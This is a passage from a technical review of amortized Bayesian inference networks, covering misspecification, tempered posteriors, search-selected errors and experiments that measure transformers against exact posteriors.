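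The transformer has no positional encoding, which would tell it the order of the inputs, and no causal masking, which would let each input draw only on earlier ones. Attention takes weighted averages, so the estimate for one driver depends on that driver's count and on the proportions of the different counts in the list. The length of the list has no effect, so repeating the whole list in the input leaves every driver's estimate unchanged.

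An ideal network of this type, trained on lists of length n, therefore treats a longer list as if it held only n observations in the same proportions. Its estimates come from a tempered posterior, which gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^(n / n_test)

Here n_test is the length of the new list. In the earlier clinic, one past patient who was ill made a prevalence of 5% five times as probable as 1%, so two such patients should make it 25 times as probable. If the network has trained on records of one patient and receives records of two, the exponent is 1/2 and the ratio stays at five. The network then gives the next patient a 4.3% chance of being ill instead of the correct 4.8%.

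The resulting uncertainty is too large and does not shrink properly as data accumulate. Cannella and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the network's excess squared error is at most of order 1/n however long the list becomes, whereas exact inference would reduce it to order 1/n_test. Transformers they trained on 512 counts kept improving on longer lists, but the improvement could level off.

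They also checked the exponent using a training prior with only two possible distributions of rates, for which they could calculate posteriors exactly. For each combination of training and test length, they compared the transformer's estimates with posteriors tempered by various exponents. The best-fitting exponent was close to n/n_test each time. A larger network of the same type would not remove the error, because it would still give the same estimates for a list and for that list with every entry duplicated. The network would need the length as a separate input. Language models usually have both positional encoding and causal masking, so the result does not carry over to them directly.

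### Errors that a search selects

People often use a network to compare many options and choose the one that looks best. Suppose a laboratory wants a harmless compound and has 1,000 candidates, each with a 50% chance of being toxic. The network correctly outputs 50% for 99.5% of compounds but outputs 40% for the rest, so its average KL divergence is about 0.0001 nats. The laboratory picks the compound with the lowest estimate. If the errors are independent, the chance that this estimate is wrong is 1 − 0.995^1000, or 99.3%. If half of the wrong estimates were too high instead of too low, the chance would still be 92%.

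A search over more candidates finds rarer and worse errors. With an average error of 0.0001 nats, the network can still output 0.01 instead of 0.5 on about one query in 16,000. A search over 1,000 candidates has a 6% chance of including at least one such error, and a search over 100,000 has a 99.8% chance.

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. It is weaker when the candidates' true probabilities differ. If some compounds have a 5% chance of being toxic and the network estimates this correctly, the laboratory will pick one of those over a compound that the network wrongly puts at 40%.

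A search that follows the network's gradient can find errors that random sampling would rarely hit. Suppose the output depends on a sum of 1,000 readings, each either added or subtracted. If random noise moves each reading up or down by a small amount ε, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 32ε. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change can move it by 1,000ε. Training on random noise therefore gives the network almost no examples of inputs like the attacker's.

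Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, tested attacks of this kind on Bayesian neural networks, which average their predictions over many settings of the weights. Fairly simple attacks succeeded even when the networks used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but computationally intensive form of MCMC. The networks' uncertainty estimates also did not reliably detect altered inputs. These results are only indirect evidence about inference networks, which learn to reproduce the posterior of a separate model, but they count against the idea that Bayesian averaging by itself protects a network from small, deliberate changes to its input.

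### Ways to reduce these errors

One remedy is to train on a broader range of queries. If developers know the distribution of queries in use and draw half of the training queries from it, w cannot exceed 2. With the same average error, the maximum share of badly answered queries in the earlier example then falls from 100% to 1%. Anticipating the queries that will arise in use is difficult. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which combines a study's own data with external data, notes that its method's accuracy depends on how broadly the simulator covers plausible mismatches between the two data sources.

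Learned inference can also become less accurate when it has to cover a wider range of problems. In another experiment by Shreshtth and colleagues, the coefficients of each regression problem came from one of K fixed vectors, and the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. The 95% intervals of two architectures contained the true values 98.0% and 99.9% of the time with K = 5, but only 31.5% and 62.3% of the time with K = 50. A lack of data in the test problems cannot explain this drop, because the vectors were typically about 19 apart and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Exact inference would therefore identify the right vector almost every time, even from the smallest datasets, which had ten observations.

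Adversarial training adds deliberately altered inputs to the training set. With simulated pairs, this can change the posterior that the network learns. If the alterations depend on the true parameter, the network converges to the correct posterior for data altered in that way. Training with the reverse KL divergence avoids this problem because it works with datasets from any source.

Developers can also average the predictions of several independently trained networks. If two networks output 0.3 and 0.7 when the correct probability is 0.5, each has a KL divergence of 0.087 nats, but their average is exactly right. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of the averaged prediction is never higher than the mean of its members' divergences, and is lower whenever the members disagree. On tables of 1,000 rows, averaging four to eight PFNs improved the log probability of the true labels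 by 1.7% to 3.1%. With eight full-size networks, the average beat the typical member on all 38 classification and 13 regression datasets in a benchmark. But if both networks output 0.3, the average is also 0.3, and comparing the networks does not reveal the error.

Refining the answer to a single query can correct errors that the networks share. *Reliable amortized variational inference with physics-based latent distribution correction* (2022) tests this on an imaging problem with a quarter to half as many signal sources as in training and noise 1.5 to 3 times as strong. It reports that refinement corrected the errors these changes caused in the pretrained network.

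Refinement after a search can take little computation because only the top-ranked answers need it. About five of the 1,000 compounds in the example have falsely low values, so the laboratory would typically have to refine about six answers to get past them. It would miss a good compound that the network had wrongly rated as toxic, unless it also refined answers further down the list.

Finally, a system can abstain from queries that look unlike its training data. *BayesFlow 2* describes a package that compares the network's summary of a real dataset with its summaries of simulated ones. In the earlier example, if a system could recognise and refuse every query that is more than ten times as common in use as in training, at most 5% of all queries in use would receive a badly wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues propose that their system withhold an answer if the predicted harm from giving it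 is too high. However, the same network makes that prediction, and their safety argument does not cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes.

Abstaining on unusual data does not prevent errors when an altered dataset looks ordinary. *Misspecification in amortized X-ray spectral inference* (2026) shifted the energy scale of a simulated X-ray detector by 3%. This biased the estimated slope of the spectrum by about 0.02, but none of the scores designed to flag unusual spectra did better than chance at detecting the change. Adding random shifts to all the training simulations did not remove the bias, because the spectra contain almost no information about the shift.

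## When the target posterior is wrong about the world

More training compute cannot correct a mistaken target posterior, as we saw with the clinic that had the wrong prevalence. Correcting it takes more data or a better model. But if every hypothesis in the model is wrong, more data can make the target more certain without making it correct.

### A coin that the prior leaves out

Suppose a statistician assumes that a coin comes up heads with probability either 0.3 or 0.6, and gives each value a prior probability of one half, but the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds of 0.6 against 0.3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, so a head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are (8/7)^50, or about 790 to one, and the value 0.6 has posterior probability 0.9987. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the odds are about 10^29 to one.

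A network trained on simulated tosses of these two coins converges to the same answers. Suppose that partway through training, after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses, it assigns probability 0.9 to a bias of 0.6 and so predicts heads on the next toss with probability 0.57. Perfect training raises this prediction to 0.5996, further from the true value of 0.5. The perfectly trained network would still pass calibration tests on simulated data, which a later section covers, because the bias is 0.6 in 99.87% of the simulated cases with 50 heads.

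The posterior settles on 0.6 because the KL divergence from the fair coin is 0.020 nats per toss for a bias of 0.6 and 0.087 for a bias of 0.3. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains that, in general, when the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest divergence from the true one.

If two wrong theories are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the prior allows only two probabilities of heads, such as 0.4 and 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. In 1,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which gives odds of about 430,000 to one for whichever value is ahead. As the tosses continue, the posterior swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one wrong value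 and near-certainty in the other.

### When a posterior finds the truth

In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to the true theory with probability one if

- the theories are countable, meaning that they could be listed one by one
- the true theory is among them and has a positive prior probability
- no two theories give the same distribution over observations
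- the observations are independent draws from the true distribution.

In the coin example, the posterior fails to converge to the true bias only because the prior gives that bias zero probability. The requirement that the true theory have positive prior probability is often called realisability. If the statistician gives a bias of 0.5 a prior probability of 1% and splits the rest equally between 0.3 and 0.6, the posterior converges to 0.5.

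The posterior converges faster when the theories differ more. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory against a rival by the KL divergence from the truth to that rival. If the coin is fair, the fair-coin theory gains an average of 0.020 nats per toss against a bias of 0.6, so it takes about 190 tosses to make up for its low prior. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, its posterior probability is above 0.9999999. Against a bias of 0.51, with the same prior odds, it would gain only 0.0002 nats per toss and need about 19,500 tosses to reach even odds.

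Some theories make identical predictions about all the available data, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when a monitoring system records harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the system works. If it fails, the evidence favours the theory about recorded harm, which is the wrong one for safety purposes.

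The proof doesn't work for uncountable sets of theories, such as all biases between 0 and 1. It relies on a theorem by Joseph Doob, which says that if the truth is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior converges to it with probability one. A theory with positive prior probability therefore cannot be an exception. But under a uniform prior on the bias, each value has probability zero, so any particular one could be an exception.

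For smooth models with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the true parameter, with a width that shrinks as 1/√n for n observations. For example, with a uniform prior and 50 heads in 100 tosses, the posterior for a coin's probability of heads has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. For richer sets of theories, Bengio and colleagues call the question of which truths a posterior can find "a delicate problem".

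Real observations are also rarely independent. Without assuming independence, the paper proves a weaker result for countable sets of theories. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1%, there is at least a 95% chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05%. The data are therefore unlikely to practically eliminate the true theory, but a wrong theory may remain more probable.

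### Real data that no simulation resembles

A network can also differ from the assumed model's posterior on data unlike its simulations. Suppose the network trains on datasets of 1,000 tosses, again with biases of 0.3 and 0.6. The simulated datasets cluster around 300 and 600 heads, and a million of them would probably include none with between 380 and 515 heads. Under the exact posterior, 0.6 becomes more probable than 0.3 at about 447 heads, but a network that switches at 510 would fit the training data equally well. For a fair coin that gives 500 heads, this network would assign almost all the probability to 0.3, while the target posterior assigns almost all of it to 0.6.

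Frazier and colleagues call this kind of error extrapolation bias. Approximate Bayesian computation is less prone to it because it keeps only simulations that resemble the observed data, whereas NPE never uses the observed data in training.

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the error with a model of how people make quick decisions. The model treats evidence as a random walk that ends in a choice when it reaches a threshold, and a network inferred its five parameters from reaction times. On 100 datasets simulated from the model, the network's posteriors were very similar to those from MCMC. The researchers then replaced 10% of the reaction times with fast guesses, very slow responses or both. On these altered datasets, the two sets of posteriors differed considerably, although both were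 based on the same wrong model.

In a simpler experiment, the network's errors depended on the size of its summary. The task was to infer the two means of a Gaussian from 100 observations with known variance. The exact posterior depends on the data only through their two averages. When the network compressed each dataset to two numbers, changing the noise or the variance hardly affected its estimates. With four numbers, the same changes caused larger errors, probably because the extra numbers carried information about the spread of the data, which had always been typical in training.

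The larger summary made the problem easier to detect, however. Schmitt and colleagues train the network so that its summaries of simulated datasets follow a standard Gaussian distribution. They then compare real and simulated summaries, as in the abstention check described earlier, and flag a mismatch if the maximum mean discrepancy is larger than chance would explain. The test missed the changed noise and variance when the summary had two numbers, but detected them when it had four. In a model of tumour cells, it almost always detected that 75% of the cells were subject to necrosis, which the simulator ignored. In a COVID-19 model, five real datasets were enough for reliable detection, but the test generally has little power with very few datasets.

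For the fair coin, the data that make the posterior certain can also reveal the misspecification. Fifty heads in 100 tosses is only two standard deviations below the 60 expected from a bias of 0.6, which is weak evidence against the model. Five hundred in 1,000 is 6.5 standard deviations below the expected 600. The posterior alone would not reveal the misspecification, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other.

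### Training on real data without known answers

Scientists usually have real datasets but don't know the true parameters behind them, so they cannot add these datasets to the simulated pairs. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, use them through a rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

P(data) = prior × likelihood / posterior

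The left side does not depend on the parameter, so the right side must be the same for every parameter value. The self-consistency loss replaces the posterior on the right side with the network's output, then takes the variance of the logarithm over parameter values. For 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a network that gives 0.3 and 0.6 equal probability produces logarithms that differ by about 67. If the two values are weighted equally, the loss is about 1,100, and it is zero at the exact posterior. The simulated pairs would provide almost no training signal for this dataset.

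Like trajectory balance and the reverse KL divergence, the loss works on data from any source and is minimized by the assumed model's posterior. Adding it to the usual log loss therefore does not change the target. In their experiments, Mishra and colleagues draw the parameter values from the network's current output. As with GFlowNets, a network that already puts nearly all its probability on 0.3 would then rarely sample 0.6, and the measured loss would be close to zero.

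They tested the method on a Gaussian with 10 unknown means, using 1,024 simulated datasets of one observation each and 32 unlabelled observations centred on 3. Each mean had a prior centred on 0 with variance 1, and the noise variance was also 1. Ordinary NPE failed completely when the observed values were around 2, and its output variance collapsed to almost zero. With the self-consistency loss, the output nearly matched the exact posterior, even for observations further out than any in training. Four unlabelled observations were enough for a clear improvement.

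Values around 2 are not very unusual for this model. About 3% of simulated observations lie at least that far from the centre, though in scattered directions, so more simulations might have fixed that failure. The share falls to about two in a million at 3 and to less than one in 10^21 at 5. At those distances, more simulations would help little in practice, even though a perfectly trained, sufficiently flexible network would be correct there in the limit.

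The method also worked on real data. Mishra and colleagues modelled yearly air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States, using 1,024 simulations and unlabelled data from eight of the countries. Ordinary NPE was highly inaccurate for many countries. With the added loss, its estimates of the main parameter agreed closely with those of Stan, a standard MCMC program, for all but one country. In a model of how neurons fire, with seven parameters and 200 readings per dataset, the loss reduced prediction errors on almost all of 1,000 datasets from outside the simulated range.

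The method needs a likelihood that can be evaluated, which many simulators lack. A second network can learn the likelihood, but then self-consistency alone no longer identifies the correct posterior, because the loss is also zero when the likelihood does not depend on the parameter and the posterior equals the prior. Mishra and colleagues therefore also train the likelihood on simulated pairs. In the Gaussian test, the method still helped, but the errors were larger than with the exact likelihood, especially in the width of the posterior.

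Domain adaptation trains the network to give real and simulated datasets similar summaries, so that the real summaries fall in the region the network was trained on. It does not need a likelihood. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* reports a "sweet spot", beyond which stronger alignment removes important information. Suppose real readings are on average 0.5 higher than simulated ones. If a faulty detector adds the 0.5, alignment can correct the error. But if the measured quantity really is higher, alignment removes part of what the scientist wants to know, and the unlabelled readings may not be enough to tell which is the case. On the Gaussian problem, Mishra and colleagues report better results with their loss than with two domain-adaptation methods.

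A third option is to change the model. *BayesFlow 2* describes adding outliers to the simulations as sometimes the simplest remedy. The network then learns the posterior of a model that includes some corrupted data. Its estimates are somewhat less accurate on clean data but can tolerate many more outliers. The fix for the coin is even simpler, which is to simulate biases across the whole range from 0 to 1. Both fixes change the target posterior. Self-consistency only brings the network closer to the old one, so a network with a perfect self-consistency loss would still assign the fair coin a bias of 0.6 with certainty.

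### Confounding bias in prior-data fitted networks

A prior can also cause errors when it includes the true hypothesis but gives too little weight to hypotheses like it. Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues found this problem in PFNs that estimate the average effect of a treatment (*Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, 2026).

Suppose half of all patients are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones, and it raises everyone's chance of recovery by 10 percentage points:

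| | Recover without the drug | Recover with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40% | 50% |
| Mild cases | 80% | 90% |
| Patients as actually treated | 72% | 58% |

A simple comparison suggests that the drug lowers recovery by 14 points, because most of the patients who took it were severely ill. The 24-point gap between this figure and the true effect comes from confounding. Here the data include severity, so adjusting for it can remove the bias.

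Melnychuk and colleagues sampled 512 datasets of 10,000 rows from the priors of three PFNs to see how much confounding those priors produce. In all three, the gap was highly concentrated around zero. They explain that when a prior generates the rules for treatment and outcomes at random, the two rules rarely depend on the same patient characteristics. A PFN trained on such datasets therefore assigns high prior probability to the simple comparison being nearly right.

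The bias from this expectation may shrink too slowly as data accumulate. The posterior standard deviation, and with it the width of a credible interval, typically shrinks as 1/√n. If the bias shrinks only as n^(−1/4), and both equal 1 at n = 1, then the bias is about three times the standard deviation with 100 patients and ten times with 10,000. The estimate approaches the truth, but the interval around it becomes less likely to contain the truth as n grows. With some very general priors, the bias may not vanish at all. In either case, a network that approximated the posterior more accurately would also reproduce the bias more accurately.

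The proposed correction combines the predicted outcomes with the propensity score, which is each patient's probability of receiving the treatment. It averages the errors in the predicted outcomes, giving more weight to patients who were unlikely to be in the group they ended up in, treated or untreated. Suppose a PFN ignores severity and predicts recovery rates of 58% with the drug and 72% without. Among treated patients, severe cases do 8 points worse than predicted and mild cases do 32 points better. Treated mild cases are rare, so each counts four times as much as a treated severe case, and the weighted average error is +12 points. Among untreated patients it is −12 points. Adding the difference of 24 points to the original estimate of −14 gives the correct effect of +10 points.

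Melnychuk and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the corrected posterior approaches the same Gaussian distribution as a standard efficient estimator from classical statistics. Its credible intervals then agree with classical confidence intervals, and the prior has no influence in the limit. The main condition is that √n times the product of the errors in the predicted outcomes and the propensity scores goes to zero, so either can be fairly inaccurate if the other is accurate enough. The correction requires samples of whole functions, which PFNs do not provide directly, so the researchers construct them by repeatedly drawing new data from the predictions and updating the predictions on those data.

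With TabPFN, the measured product of errors fell until about 5,000 training rows and then rose again, so the condition seems to fail for large datasets. The paper attributes this to poor estimates of propensity scores near 0 and 1. In a comparison of two corrected and two uncorrected versions of TabPFN on 77 benchmark datasets, with ten runs each, a corrected version came closest to the classical distribution in 71% of runs. That percentage does not measure how large the improvements were. The correction changed little for CausalPFN, whose simulated training data included each patient's outcome both with and without treatment.

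### A prior over all programs

One response to misspecification is to use a prior that includes every computable hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in the 1960s. It gives each program that defines a distribution over data a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the program's length in bits. If some program describes the world correctly, that program has positive prior probability.

This guarantees good predictions in the long run, even when observations depend on each other. The probability that the mixture gives to the data is a sum over programs, so it is at least 2^(−K) times the probability under the true program. The mixture's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the true program by at most K × log 2. For a program of 1,000 bits, the excess is at most 693 nats, or an average of about 0.0007 nats per prediction over a million predictions.

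But no algorithm can compute this posterior exactly, because that would require deciding which programs ever produce an output. Limits on program length and running time make the problem computable, but there are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits. A simulator would almost never draw the true program, and a sampler trained from a score would still have to find it. The prior also includes candidate one-way functions, and a network would have to invert them to answer every query accurately. A universal prior thus removes misspecification, but no feasible network could match the resulting posterior on every query.

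In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list tractable inference and the size of the theories as open problems. They suggest using amortized inference to make inference tractable. They hope to derive safety bounds from partial explanations, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world.

A less ambitious approach is to include hypotheses that are close enough to the truth for the purpose at hand. If the statistician adds a third hypothesis, that the bias is 0.49, the posterior converges to it, and the expected log loss is only 0.0002 nats per toss higher than under the true bias. The posterior would still end up putting nearly all its probability on a wrong value, even though its predictions would be nearly right.

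## Error measured against posteriors that are known exactly

In most problems that call for an inference network, researchers can't compute the target posterior p, so they have to infer the network's error from bounds, loss curves or indirect tests. On some simpler problems, a formula or an exact algorithm gives p for every query. Researchers can then train a network on simulated examples in the usual way and measure how far its output q is from p. This is the most direct evidence about convergence, because any difference between q and p is the network's error, while a high loss can also come from a noisy problem.

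### Which architectures came close

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained several kinds of network on problems with exactly known posteriors. In one problem, each sequence reveals a random one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and Bayes' rule gives each a probability of one quarter for the next input. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings, so a network can't memorise them.

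Another problem uses hidden Markov models with five hidden states and five symbols. The input lists the model's probabilities and then the observations, so the network doesn't have to infer the model, but it must update its probability distribution over the hidden states after every observation.

The main measure is the entropy error, the average absolute difference in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats) between the entropy of the network's output and that of the exact posterior. On the matchings, a transformer with 2.67 million weights reached an error of 0.003 bits after 150,000 training steps, each with 64 new sequences. On the hidden Markov models, a transformer with 2.68 million weights reached 0.000075 bits after 100,000 steps.

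Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformer with Mamba, the older LSTM and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Mamba and the LSTM read the input one item at a time and keep a memory of fixed size, which Mamba updates in a way that depends more flexibly on the input. The MLP is a plain network that receives the whole input at once. A third task, which involves no uncertainty, tested whether a network could look up the partner of a given item in a list of pairs.

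| Architecture | Matchings: entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov models: entropy error (bits) | Look-up: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% (chance) |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

In the first two tasks, all four architectures were trained with the same loss function, which the exact posterior predictive minimizes. The LSTM came close to that minimum on the matchings, which only require keeping track of the outputs that have already appeared. On the hidden Markov models it did no better than the MLP. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that architectures differ in which steps of Bayesian inference they can carry out, but they claim this only for their own training procedure. A large enough MLP could represent the exact answer for inputs of this length, but an MLP about the size of the transformer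 did not learn it with the same training.

The transformer in the table has an error of 0.049 bits on the hidden Markov models, about 650 times that of the other transformer, although the two are almost the same size. According to the paper, the more accurate one was optimised for the task. Design and training details can therefore matter far more than the number of weights.

Entropy is also an incomplete measure. If four outputs remain possible but the network assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of four others that have already appeared, its entropy error is zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also report KL divergences and total variation distances, but these figures are inconsistent. For the hidden Markov models, they give an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance can be at most 0.0074 at that divergence.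 Either at least one of the numbers is wrong, or the paper defines one of them in an unusual way. The network still seems close to the exact answer, but its precise error is uncertain.

The error was larger on a problem with continuous unknowns. A transformer with 857,000 weights predicted the next value in a linear regression with three coefficients, given six data points. Its KL divergence from the exact prediction was 0.034 nats after 50,000 steps, compared with 0.22 for an MLP of the same size.

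For the matchings, the error was still falling between 100,000 and 150,000 steps, mostly at the end of the sequences, where few outputs remain. Agarwal and colleagues did not track the error over training for the other tasks or vary the size of a given architecture, but they did vary the input length. The more accurate hidden Markov transformer was trained on 20 observations, and its error rose to 0.013 bits with 30 and 0.029 bits with 50. A version without attention in its top two layers had an error of only 0.0016 bits with 20 observations but 1.79 bits with 50, out of a possible 2.32.

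### How the gap changes with size and training

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, varied both the size and training of transformers and measured how much their log loss exceeded that of the exact posterior predictive. When the test sequences come from the training prior, this gap is the average KL divergence from p to q.

The simplest problem is a coin with an unknown bias. One network trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. After eight heads in ten tosses, the correct probability of another head is 0.80 under the first prior and 0.75 under the second. The networks had two layers and about 117,000 weights, and each trained on 1.28 million sequences. Their average KL divergences were about 0.00001 bits, so each had learned its prior almost perfectly.

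A harder problem has 16 symbols, each of which stands for a pair of hidden values. The first value has two possibilities and the second has eight, and each follows its own Markov chain, in which the next value depends only on the current one. Each sequence uses its own random table to match symbols to pairs, so the exact predictor must average over 259,459,200 distinguishable tables. Feder and Urbanke trained each size of network twice, with different random seeds, and measured the gap after 1,024 symbols.

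| Layers | Weights (millions) | Training sequences (millions) | Gap, first run (bits) | Gap, second run (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 0.105 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25.6 | 0.091 | 0.082 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 0.071 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 25.6 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 0.0024 | 0.0018 |

The convergence claim predicts this pattern. The two-layer networks did about as well as exact inference under a simpler model that ignores the pairs, while the eight-layer networks came close to the true optimum. Doubling the eight-layer networks' training from 12.8 to 25.6 million sequences cut their gap to the optimum by 0.0033 bits in each run, to less than half its previous value. The learning rate was falling over the same period, so the extra sequences may not explain the whole improvement. The eight-layer networks also followed a different training schedule from the smaller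 ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

The four-layer results show that convergence is not guaranteed. The second run reached 0.019 bits, so a network of this size can represent an answer at least that good, and most of the first run's 0.069 bits cannot be approximation error. Estimation error is also unlikely, because both runs trained on the same number of new sequences. The excess is therefore probably optimisation error. Four times as much training lowered it by only 0.0024 bits, but Feder and Urbanke kept the learning rate low during the extra steps, and a higher rate might have helped.

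The gap after 1,024 symbols also understates the error earlier in the sequence. After 256 symbols, when the data have narrowed down the possible tables but not yet identified one, the eight-layer gap was between 0.022 and 0.025 bits, about ten times as large. Over all 1,024 predictions, the gaps added up to 9.6 bits in one run and 8.5 in the other. These small errors compound when the predictions are multiplied together, so exact inference typically gave a whole sequence a probability several hundred times higher than the network did.

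Another problem uses 64 symbols, and the network must infer from the whole sequence which ones are common. In the simplest version, where successive symbols are independent, the four-layer networks levelled off. Their gaps after 1,024 symbols were 0.0090 and 0.0085 bits with 6.4 million training sequences, and 0.0089 and 0.0084 bits with 25.6 million, where the extra steps again used a low learning rate. The eight-layer networks reached 0.0041 and 0.0025 bits and were still improving.

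A network that has learned the target posterior should also reproduce that posterior's errors on data the training model did not generate. Feder and Urbanke tested this with networks trained on an alphabet of 64 symbols, each standing for a pair of values according to a fixed table. They then scrambled the symbols so that the two values no longer followed independent chains. The exact predictor for the training model still treats the chains as independent. After 1,024 symbols, in the more strongly patterned of two cases, its loss was 2.299 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the true source, and a two-layer transformer's loss was 2.309 bits higher.

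This contrasts with the networks in the previous section that departed from their target posterior on unfamiliar data. The match is less close after fewer symbols. After 32 symbols, the gap to the exact predictor was 0.209 bits for the two-layer transformer and 0.062 bits for a four-layer network. The scrambled sequences may also be an easy test, because a network can handle them by counting the same things it counted in training.

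### Whole posteriors compared with Monte Carlo samples

The experiments so far compare predictions of a single next value. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, compared joint posteriors over all the parameters of a statistical model. Their transformer reads a dataset, and a second part of the network turns random Gaussian noise into posterior samples by moving each noise point step by step along a learned direction. They trained a separate network for each variant of three types of model:

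- generalised linear models, which extend linear regression to other kinds of outcome
- factor analysis, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones
- Gaussian mixtures, which divide the data into clusters.

Reuter and colleagues tested the network on 50 simulated and 17 real datasets. For each one, they compared 1,000 samples from the network with samples from the exact posterior, where a formula exists, or from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They then used a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its score is the chance that, given one sample from each set, it correctly identifies which is which. A score of 0.5 means it can't distinguish the sets, and a score of 1 means it always can.

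The score also gives a lower bound on the total variation distance δ between the two distributions, because no classifier can score above 1/2 + δ − δ²/2. The last column of the table shows the bound calculated from the network's score, ignoring sampling error.

| Statistical model | Datasets | Score, best variational method | Score, network | Implied distance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear | Simulated | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.17 |
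| Generalised linear | Real | 0.664 | 0.648 | 0.16 |
| Factor analysis | Simulated | 0.987 | 0.568 | 0.07 |
| Factor analysis | Real | 0.902 | 0.751 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian mixture | Simulated | 0.985 | 0.825 | 0.41 |
| Gaussian mixture | Real | 0.957 | 0.881 | 0.51 |

On this measure, the network was closer to the reference than every variational method in all six comparisons. In one simulated mixture problem, it recovered both peaks of the posterior, while the variational methods recovered only one. Other measures were less favourable. On real data, the network had a higher Wasserstein distance than the best variational method in both factor analysis and generalised linear models. This distance measures how far samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Reuter and colleagues suspect that numerical problems affected the factor analysis result.

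They describe the network's samples as very similar to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but the implied distances suggest more caution. For simulated mixtures, the two methods typically assign probabilities at least 0.41 apart to some statement about the parameters. They may agree much more closely on individual parameters, since the classifier uses all of them together. Some of the difference may also come from the reference, because Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can misestimate the relative size of separate peaks.

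With 20 or 50 parameters in the generalised linear models, the network was no better than the variational methods. Reuter and colleagues suggest that their measures may fail to detect differences in so many dimensions. The network's accuracy also fell as the test data moved further from the training distribution. The comparisons use networks only after training, so they do not show whether the error was still falling when training ended.

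### Training on a limited list of tasks

In all of these experiments, the simulator could draw new parameters for every training example. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead trained a transformer on tasks drawn from a fixed list of M tasks, with new data each time. Each task was a linear regression with eight fixed coefficients, and the transformer predicted the next value from up to 16 noisy examples.

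Two Bayesian answers are possible here. One is the target posterior for the training distribution, which gives weight only to the M tasks on the list, according to how well each fits the examples. The other is ridge regression, which is exact if the coefficients have a Gaussian prior and so can take any value. In a simpler case, there is one coefficient and the list contains only 1 and 2. If the data come from a coefficient of 3, the list-based posterior will settle on 2 however many examples there are, whereas ridge regression will approach 3.

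The list-based posterior gives the lowest training loss. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer followed it closely and did poorly on tasks not on the list. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training examples while keeping the list fixed. With fewer than about 16,000 tasks, the additional examples brought the network closer to the list-based posterior. Beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, they brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the network could have achieved a lower training loss.

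The main network had 8 layers and trained for 500,000 steps with 256 sequences per step. At 32,768 tasks, it trained on each task about 3,900 times, so the problem was not too little training on each task. Doubling either the steps or the sequences per step did not change the threshold. A smaller network had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it four times as long did not change this. Giving the smaller network more layers or wider ones raised its threshold, while weight decay lowered the main network's threshold.

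Here, more training did not move the network towards the unique minimum of its loss, and it is less clear whether it eventually would. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) describe training as a trade-off between how well a solution fits and how complex it is. The list-based solution fits better but is more complex, because the network has to store every task. They find that the time needed to switch from the general solution to the list-based one grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. If their account is right, a network above the threshold may need far more training, and perhaps more weights, to reach the list-based solution.

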